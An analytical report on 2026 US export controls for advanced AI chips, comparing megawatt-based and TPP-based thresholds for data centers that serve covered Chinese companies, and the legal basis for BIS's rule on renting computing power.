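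The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which its sponsors released on September 30, 2026, has one of the broadest definitions of a large computing load. According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), its main protections for other electricity customers would apply to computing loads of at least 20 megawatts, whether at one site or at several under common ownership or control. A project built in phases would count if it is reasonably expected to reach 20 megawatts when complete. Computing equipment that is ancillary to a facility with another main purpose would not count.

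Even this bill uses more than one definition of a data center. For transmission prices, it refers to buildings or installations at one location, with no minimum size. For reporting, it refers to a user or a group of users in the same place. Legal 500 notes that a project could fall within one definition but not another.

Most of the other proposals do not count demand beyond a single site or campus. BTW Media reports that H.R. 9340, which a House committee approved 52 to 0 in July, would apply to data centers with a combined peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at a single site or campus. A bill on the Senate Energy Committee's website also covers loads at adjacent sites that share electric infrastructure and are under common ownership, control or affiliation, if they have at least 150 megawatts behind one grid connection. That bill counts later phases of development too. A bill in the U.S.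 Senate (2026) has a 50-megawatt threshold and leaves the regulator to decide what counts as a single site, taking ownership into account.

The U.S. House's *H.R. 8241* also uses a 50-megawatt threshold but allows a data center to be a facility within a larger building. Under a similar definition, the 3-megawatt tenant might count separately from the 40-megawatt site around it. The bill would let the regulator add further criteria, including provisions against circumvention, so lawmakers wouldn't have to foresee every arrangement.

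Ownership is fairly easy to check, but an export rule would have to specify whether it means the owner of the building or the owner of the chips. Megaspeed's chips were in buildings belonging to several companies, so a rule based on building ownership would have treated the buildings as separate sites, while one based on chip ownership would have counted them together.

A common-ownership rule also adds up the capacity of sites that never work together. A hosting company with ten 2-megawatt sites in ten cities would reach 20 megawatts even if all of them served only local websites. Counting this way is reasonable if the aim is to make large electricity customers pay their share, but the total is a poor guide to what the company could train. The exclusion for ancillary equipment would be a mistake in an export rule, because an AI cluster inside a steel plant can train a model just as well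 as one in a dedicated data center.

### Adding up sites by shared work

The November 2026 rule adds sites together if they operate "as a unified whole", a phrase WilmerHale quotes from the rule. The license requirement depends on how much computing power covered companies can use at one data center or across linked ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that physical or digital networks must enable linked sites to operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. The sites don't need a common owner or a private cable.

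The table compares these approaches with two ways of applying the 10-megawatt threshold. The bill would apply only in the United States, but its column does not reflect that limit.

| Case | 10 MW per building | 10 MW per campus, including likely expansion | 20 MW under common control at full buildout | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 MW shared site, 3 MW AI tenant | Above, unless only the tenant's space counts | Above, unless only the tenant's space counts | Above for the whole site; the tenant alone is below | Counts what covered companies can use. The tenant could exceed the limit by itself. |
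| Two 6 MW buildings on one campus | Both below | Above | Below, unless the owner has another 8 MW elsewhere | Adds covered companies' use in both buildings if they operate as one |
| 9 MW site with a permit for 24 MW | Below | Above, if the expansion is likely | Above, if the expansion is likely | Counts what covered companies use or will use, whatever the permit allows |

The bill would miss the two 6-megawatt buildings, even if they ran as a single cluster, because its threshold is twice as high. With a 10-megawatt threshold, its method of counting would catch them.

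The number of megawatts matters much less under the November rule. If the 3-megawatt tenant fills its space with H100s, they have an aggregate TPP of about 37 million, three times the 12 million limit, so the tenant would reach the limit by renting only about a third of them to covered companies. Each of the 6-megawatt buildings could hold about six times the limit. Adding the buildings together therefore makes a difference only if covered companies use less than the limit in each building but more than the limit in total, for example 8 million TPP in each.

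Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that even in this example, it is unclear whether to add the computing power used by different companies. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 8 million TPP at linked sites, each is below the limit, but their combined total is above it. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the way of adding sites as key issues for public comments, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027.

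The definition of linked sites may also fit ordinary cloud services better than distributed training. Traefik Labs, the company in the Help Net Security report, sells a system that takes requests at one entry point, sends each to a permitted site and redirects traffic when a site fails. This looks like sharing resources and balancing workloads, although no training run spans the sites. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each group works on its own data and exchanges only parts of the model. The groups are clearly training one model together, so the rule should cover them, but BIS could remove any doubt by listing joint training in the definition.

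An overly broad definition does limited harm here because the rule counts only what covered companies use. A cloud provider with fifty linked sites and no covered companies as customers would still have a total of zero. The same definition would be much worse in a rule based on total megawatts, since a provider's whole international network could count as one data center.

Work shared between sites is hard to count mainly because it is hard to detect. A satellite image can show two buildings on one campus but not whether their networks operate as one, and operators can link sites long after the chips arrive. The operator may then need a license, because a change of use counts as a transfer. The original seller may never learn of the change. If a customer uses two unrelated providers for one training run, neither provider may know about the other.

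A seller deciding which buyers to question should probably count the power of the whole campus, including any likely expansion. This total is easy to check and would catch both the two 6-megawatt buildings and the growing 9-megawatt site. The seller should also ask which other sites the buyer controls and whether they share work, because a campus total would miss the two data centers that WhiteFiber has joined across 83 kilometers.

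## Limits set in computing power instead of megawatts

Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad that gives covered companies more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP scores of a group of chips. It takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million, and their servers draw about 1 megawatt. The 10-megawatt threshold in the May 2025 guidance concerns everything a site could run, while the November rule counts only the computing power that covered companies get, so the new limit is not ten times stricter. A 200-megawatt data center has a count of zero if none of its customers are covered companies.

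### The AI Diffusion Rule's quotas

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had set limits in total processing performance (TPP) before. In January 2025, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could receive unlimited chips, as long as the buyer was not a covered company. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, got quotas in TPP.

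A single customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year without a license, in any number of shipments, according to Mondaq. The White House described this as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. Each country in the third group also had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or up to twice that if its government gave Washington satisfactory security commitments, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025).

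The default allocation equals about 49,900 H100s, or 64 megawatts of servers. If Megaspeed had filled the 68.4 megawatts earmarked for it in Malaysia with H100 servers, one customer at one operator would have exceeded the whole country's allocation. In *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), Hughes Hubbard & Reed compared the system to wartime rationing and expected companies to compete for their country's quota. A company that passed BIS's security review could avoid this competition, because it would have its own allowance of about 300,000 H100s, more than six times the national one.

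The quota applied to each company receiving chips, so a smuggler with ten shell companies could have ordered ten quotas every calendar year. BIS never had to deal with this loophole because, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

### A reporting line and a draft treaty

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used a simpler measure, operations per second. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, companies had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training, if its machines were in one data center and connected by fast enough links. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

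The order did not specify the bit length of the operations, which greatly affects how much hardware and power it takes to reach 10^20 a second. With 16-bit operations, it takes about 101,000 H100s, whose servers draw 129 megawatts. With 8-bit operations, it takes half as many. Forty of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks could reach the same speed in 4-bit arithmetic with only 9 megawatts. TPP removes most of this ambiguity by multiplying speed by bit length.

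Some treaty proposals set much lower limits. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligent AI. It would place clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s are only enough to run one copy of a large open model, so the limit would cover many sites that do no training, along with many university laboratories. It suits a treaty meant to restrain every developer, including American ones, but BIS does not have that aim.

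### When the November rule requires a license

The new limit is in section 744.24 of the EAR. A seller needs a license if it has knowledge, at the time of the transaction, that advanced chips are going to a data center that "is providing or will provide" more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for covered companies. The requirement applies in every foreign country, including close allies. It does not apply inside the United States because, as National Law Review points out, the chips installed there have not been exported. It would not, for example, stop a Chinese company from renting 5,000 H100s in Texas.

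BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial a covered company faces when it tries to buy the same chips in a third country.

On a literal reading, the license requirement depends on the data center's total computing power for covered companies, regardless of who will use the chips being shipped. Suppose a Japanese provider has 15,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese games company. Those 700 have an aggregate TPP of 11.1 million, so the provider's suppliers can keep delivering without a license under this section. If the games company rents another 100, the total rises to 12.7 million, and even a replacement server for a Japanese hospital's cluster at the same site would then need a license. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to covered companies from the rest.

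The words "to or for" extend the control to some indirect customers. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that the control also covers a customer outside the countries of concern if it trains models for a covered company or provides models to one. A Singapore software firm that rents 1,000 H100s and supplies a model to a bank in Shanghai could therefore put its provider over the limit. It is unclear whether all 1,000 chips would count or only those used for the bank.

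The rule also applies to chips already installed. If a data center later starts providing this much computing power to covered companies, the owner, operator or other party making the change must get a license from BIS. In the Japanese example, the provider would need a license before renting out the extra 100 chips, even though no hardware would move. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for data centers run by US companies. A supplier that ships without a license must warn the recipient about this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

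### What sellers have to find out

Under the May 2025 guidance, a seller looked for assurances about a compute provider's users. BIS now expects the seller to obtain information about the provider's customer checks, including whether anyone in a country of concern directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. BIS added ownership and control to keep companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs.

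The checks cover ownership, but the license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Suppose three unrelated Chinese investors each own 20% of a startup that its founders run from Singapore. The startup has no Chinese parent in the usual sense, but the checks would show that it is 60% Chinese-owned. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control. Jones Day goes further and describes the license requirement as covering any entity that Chinese persons own or control. BIS's summary supports the narrower reading, since it defines the restricted companies by headquarters and ultimate parent. Cautious sellers may still apply for a license, and so follow the broader reading in practice even if it is wrong.

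If a foreign data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the matter before shipping. Previously, a refusal was a red flag from which BIS might later infer knowledge. The change makes it harder for a seller to benefit when a customer withholds information. It also affects providers that aren't hiding anything. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need.

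### Recommender systems and existing providers

BIS exempts computing power that a data center provides only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show a user. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, and it must not generate new content. The exporter must also report the arrangement to BIS.

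This matters to a company like ByteDance, which depends mainly on recommending videos but also develops generative models. A cluster that ranks videos during the day and trains a chatbot at night would fall outside the exemption. Its chips could be identical to those in an exempt cluster, and a provider couldn't tell the two clusters apart by TPP or power supply. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it relies on the provider knowing what its customer runs.

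Providers that already served covered companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Applying by that date is not enough, so a slow review could interrupt a lawful service. The requirement applies to providers of "significant" computing power. WilmerHale observes that BIS did not define "significant" here, although it seems to mean the 12 million limit, and did not identify which prohibition a provider would violate by continuing without a license.

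The stated penalty is "future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a provider that buys new chips every few months, but less so to one that already has all the hardware it needs for the next two years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's May 2026 guidance allowed genuine operators to keep using their chips "until further notice". The November rule appears to end that permission for operators above the new limit.

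### Five countries and the United Arab Emirates

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The requirement applies regardless of the number of chips or the size of the site, so a supplier needs a license whether it sends a Malaysian company one H100 server or a thousand.

Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports its shipments monthly. National Law Review (2026) lists what the reports must contain, including the recipient and its parent, the final destination, the product, the quantity and the TPP. BIS could add up the reports to estimate how much computing power each American operator has in each of the five countries, but it would still have to find out who rents that power. Zenlayer, the Los Angeles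 company that took over Megaspeed's space in Malaysia, could probably receive chips on these terms, but the 12 million limit would apply if it rented them to covered companies.

Law firms disagree about whether the rule added a sixth destination. Holland & Knight lists a new license requirement for the UAE, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists only the other five, as does BIS's summary. Chips for the UAE need a license unless they are going to an approved recipient, but this was already true before November.

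BIS's July rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the UAE to a more favorable country group. That change would have ended the license requirement as BIS then enforced it, but BIS kept the requirement except where the final recipient and all end users are Emirati government agencies or companies on an approved list. The list includes Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and five other US companies. It also includes two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, whose approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS extends it.

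The disagreement probably comes from how BIS drafted the July rule. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) points out that BIS wrote the UAE into the regulation only for the less powerful group of controlled chips. For the most powerful ones, it announced that it would keep enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement there. When BIS rescinded the worldwide requirement in November, it had to add text naming the UAE to keep the license requirement that already applied there.

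Approval does not override the EAR's part 744 controls on users and uses, which include BIS's limit of 12 million TPP. Microsoft can receive chips in Abu Dhabi without a destination license, but its supplier would still need a license if the supplier knew that the data center would provide more than 12 million TPP to covered companies.

### The 10-megawatt guidance after November

The May 2025 guidance appears to remain in effect. In its summary of the November rule, BIS does not mention withdrawing it, and law firms do not list it among the rescinded measures, which all belong to the AI Diffusion Rule. The catch-all controls that the guidance explains are also still in force.

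The 10-megawatt guidance now matters in fewer cases. In the five diversion-risk countries, most sales need a license whatever the size of the site, so BIS staff can vet them directly. Elsewhere, the November rule requires sellers to learn about a data center's customers even if the site draws only 3 megawatts. The guidance still matters for a large site whose covered customers stay below the new limit, because the catch-all controls on weapons and military intelligence apply to any amount of computing power.

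### The limits side by side

This table converts each limit to megawatts using the H100's TPP of 15,832 and 1.275 kilowatts of server power per chip. Cooling and other overhead would add about 30% to the power figures.

| Limit | What it measures | Aggregate TPP | H100s | Megawatts of servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (2025) | Computing power of any cluster | 253,000 | 16 | 0.02 |
| November 2026 rule | Computing power provided to covered companies at one data center or linked ones | 12 million | 758 | 1.0 |
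| AI Diffusion Rule, per customer | Chips received in a calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 2.2 |
| May 2025 guidance | Everything a site could run | 124 million | 7,800 | 10 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, per country | Chips sent under the default allocation | 790 million | 49,900 | 64 |
| Executive order (2023) | Peak speed of one cluster | 0.8 to 1.6 billion | 50,500 to 101,000 | 64 to 129 |

WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low" and expects it to affect more companies than the AI Diffusion Rule's quota per customer, which was more than twice as high. However, the new limit is stricter for compute providers with Chinese customers and more lenient for almost everyone else outside the five countries. For example, an Indian bank buying 3,000 H100s for its own use would have exceeded the old quota, but the new limit does not affect it because it provides nothing to covered companies.

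The limit also allows a fair amount of computing. At 40% utilization, 757 H100s could complete the initial training of a model like Kimi K2 in about 116 days, though a model like GPT-4 would take more than two years. A covered company could stay under the limit at each of several unconnected providers. It could not easily train one very large model that way, but it would have plenty of capacity for experiments and for answering users' requests.

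### Which measure works better

TPP measures computing power much more accurately than megawatts do, because it does not depend on guesses about a site's hardware. Two people who know which chips a site has will calculate the same TPP.

Even so, TPP can be misleading because it reflects only the bit length at which a chip scores highest. A covered company can rent up to 333 B200s under the limit, but only 222 of the newer B300s. The two chips are about equally fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so a company that trains that way gets a third less computing power if it rents B300s. Like a FLOP count, TPP is also a poor guide to how well a site runs finished models.

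A limit in TPP restricts how fast a customer can compute, not how much computing it does. A company that rents 800 H100s for a week is over the limit, while one that rents 700 for a year is under it, although the second can do about 45 times as much computing. A limit in megawatts has the same defect. A limit on total chip-hours would be closer to what matters for training, but a provider would learn only gradually that a customer was approaching it.

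As chips improve, a fixed limit in megawatts will soon allow more computing power, while one in TPP will allow fewer chips. The limit of 12 million TPP equals about four and a half of Nvidia's GB200 racks or three GB300 racks. A single Vera Rubin rack could exceed it, since Nvidia's figure for running models works out to 14.4 million TPP.

A relative limit can avoid this problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security set one in its January 2026 rule on exports to China, which caps a product's shipments to China at 50% of its US shipments. Such a cap rises and falls with the market, but it isn't based on how much computing is dangerous.

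Electrical power is easier to check from outside than the computing power that covered companies use, which appears only in contracts and the provider's own records. To apply the November limit, a seller must know the TPP of its own shipment, who rents the chips, who owns those customers, and whether other sites count.

The November limit sets a more exact number than the 10-megawatt threshold, but its wording leaves at least as much room for dispute. Under the 10-megawatt threshold, a seller and BIS could disagree about cooling, spare capacity or a planned expansion. Under the November limit, they can disagree about whether a customer is under Chinese control, whether sites are linked, and whether "access" means the chips a customer has reserved or the most it could use.

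Under the power threshold, lawful users of any large site face questions, even if the site has never had a Chinese customer. The November rule doesn't require a license for such a site, but its suppliers must still document its customers, and many smaller sites now face the same checks. A university with 100 H100s could not reach 12 million TPP even if it rented out every chip, so its supplier should be able to end the checks early unless the university has linked sites elsewhere.

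### Screening by power and licensing by TPP

The natural compromise is to use power to decide which sites to look at and TPP to decide who needs a license. Screening happens early, when a seller may know little more than a site's location and size. A rough figure is enough at that stage because an error leads only to a few extra questions. A license requirement needs more precision because a mistake can bring penalties, and a company should be able to work out in advance whether it is complying. The requirement also should not depend on the efficiency of a building's cooling system, which affects power use but not TPP.

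INF Tech's racks in Jakarta were far over the November limit but needed too little power to reach 10 megawatts on their own. A seller that questioned only buyers above 10 megawatts could miss an order like that.

To be sure that a site cannot exceed 12 million TPP, a seller would need a much lower power threshold, as little as 0.2 megawatts of servers for the newest racks. Ordinary office buildings with a server room would exceed that threshold, as would almost every serious buyer of advanced chips. A seller could then use power to clear a few very small sites, but not to distinguish among the rest.

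Some critics would go further and drop power, since a seller now has to ask about customers anyway. Their argument is mostly right about whether to ask, but less persuasive about how thoroughly to check the answers. A provider with 50 megawatts that claims to rent nothing to covered companies could be concealing far more computing power than one with 2 megawatts, so it makes sense to spend more on auditing the larger one. Power use can also expose a false answer. For example, a provider that reports 500 H100s in total but uses 5 megawatts for its AI servers has left something out of its report.

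TPP also has a weakness as a legal standard. BIS is concerned about military and intelligence uses, but a limit of 12 million TPP is no better than one of 10 megawatts at distinguishing a weapons laboratory from an online shop. Case-by-case review can distinguish them if applicants disclose their customers honestly. The limit mainly determines whose customers BIS can examine, so it is closer to a screening tool than assumed in the compromise.

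### Can BIS regulate a service?

BIS's authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports, reexports and transfers of items under US jurisdiction. A company that rents out a chip does not ship it to the user, and WilmerHale describes the November rule as a significant exception to BIS's earlier advice that computing services were outside the EAR.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would settle the matter by extending BIS's authority to the use of controlled chips through cloud services. According to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026), the House passed it by a large majority in mid-January 2026. It had not become law when BIS issued the rule, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the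 additional authority. That is awkward now that BIS is acting without it, though agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

BIS's case is strongest for new shipments. Requiring a license for chips that the seller knows will serve a prohibited use is an ordinary end-use control, much like the existing ones for missiles. The case is weaker for chips already abroad, where BIS relies on the idea that a new use is a transfer within the country, even if a provider has only accepted a customer. It is weakest for the 90-day requirement for existing services, since the use may not have changed. A court could uphold the rule for new sales and still reject it for some installed chips.

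The way BIS made the rule has added to the doubts. In its announcement, BIS described the text as written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that government agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

### Whether rental was already illegal

BIS also claims that some rentals have needed a license since November 2023, because it now reads the 2023 control as applying to data centers where a covered company uses more than 50% of the computing power.

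Unlike the new limit, this older control has no minimum amount. If a provider has 100 H100s and a Chinese company rents 51 of them, the older control applies, although the rented chips total only about 0.8 million TPP. If the provider has 10,000 and the Chinese company rents 4,000, the older control does not apply on this basis, but the new limit applies because the rented chips total 63 million TPP. A provider can also comply with the 50% test by adding capacity for other customers until the Chinese company's share falls below half.

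BIS's reading has some support. In 2023, BIS said one reason for the control was that Chinese companies might set up cloud servers in other countries, and a data center that a provider builds for one Chinese tenant is close to that. The control's wording, "for an entity", is also broader than "to an entity".

Most of the other evidence is against this claim. In the same 2023 rule, BIS asked the public what further controls might suit companies that rent out computing power, which suggests it did not think it had already covered them. Law firms still describe rental as having been possible until now. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) states that companies in the restricted countries had been able to use advanced chips remotely by renting capacity elsewhere. BIS did not publish the 50% figure before November 2026, and a provider could hardly have guessed it. The claim is most plausible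 for deals in which a covered company arranged the purchase, as Alibaba allegedly did, and least plausible for a provider that happened to have one large Chinese customer.

Providers that answer BIS's call for voluntary disclosure may be admitting to something a court would not consider a violation, but staying silent risks a larger penalty if BIS turns out to be right.

### Early reactions

The immediate problem for providers is their existing contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises them to work out which customers the rule affects, who is responsible for getting a license, and how much revenue they could lose if BIS refuses one. Katten also warns the banks and investors that finance data centers, but offers operators in allied countries some reassurance that they can still buy American chips.

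Host governments have reason to cooperate because the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements. Malaysia has so far responded by narrowing its planned disclosure law to chips that US export controls cover. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the president has also talked about restricting American operators' data centers abroad, with no indication yet of what that would mean.

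Chinese companies tried to secure foreign capacity in the days before BIS released the rule. They had ten months' warning, because the House vote in January had put their plans for computing abroad in doubt. Those that rented early may keep their access only if their providers get licenses. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, which leaves it four weeks to make any changes before the deadline for existing providers.
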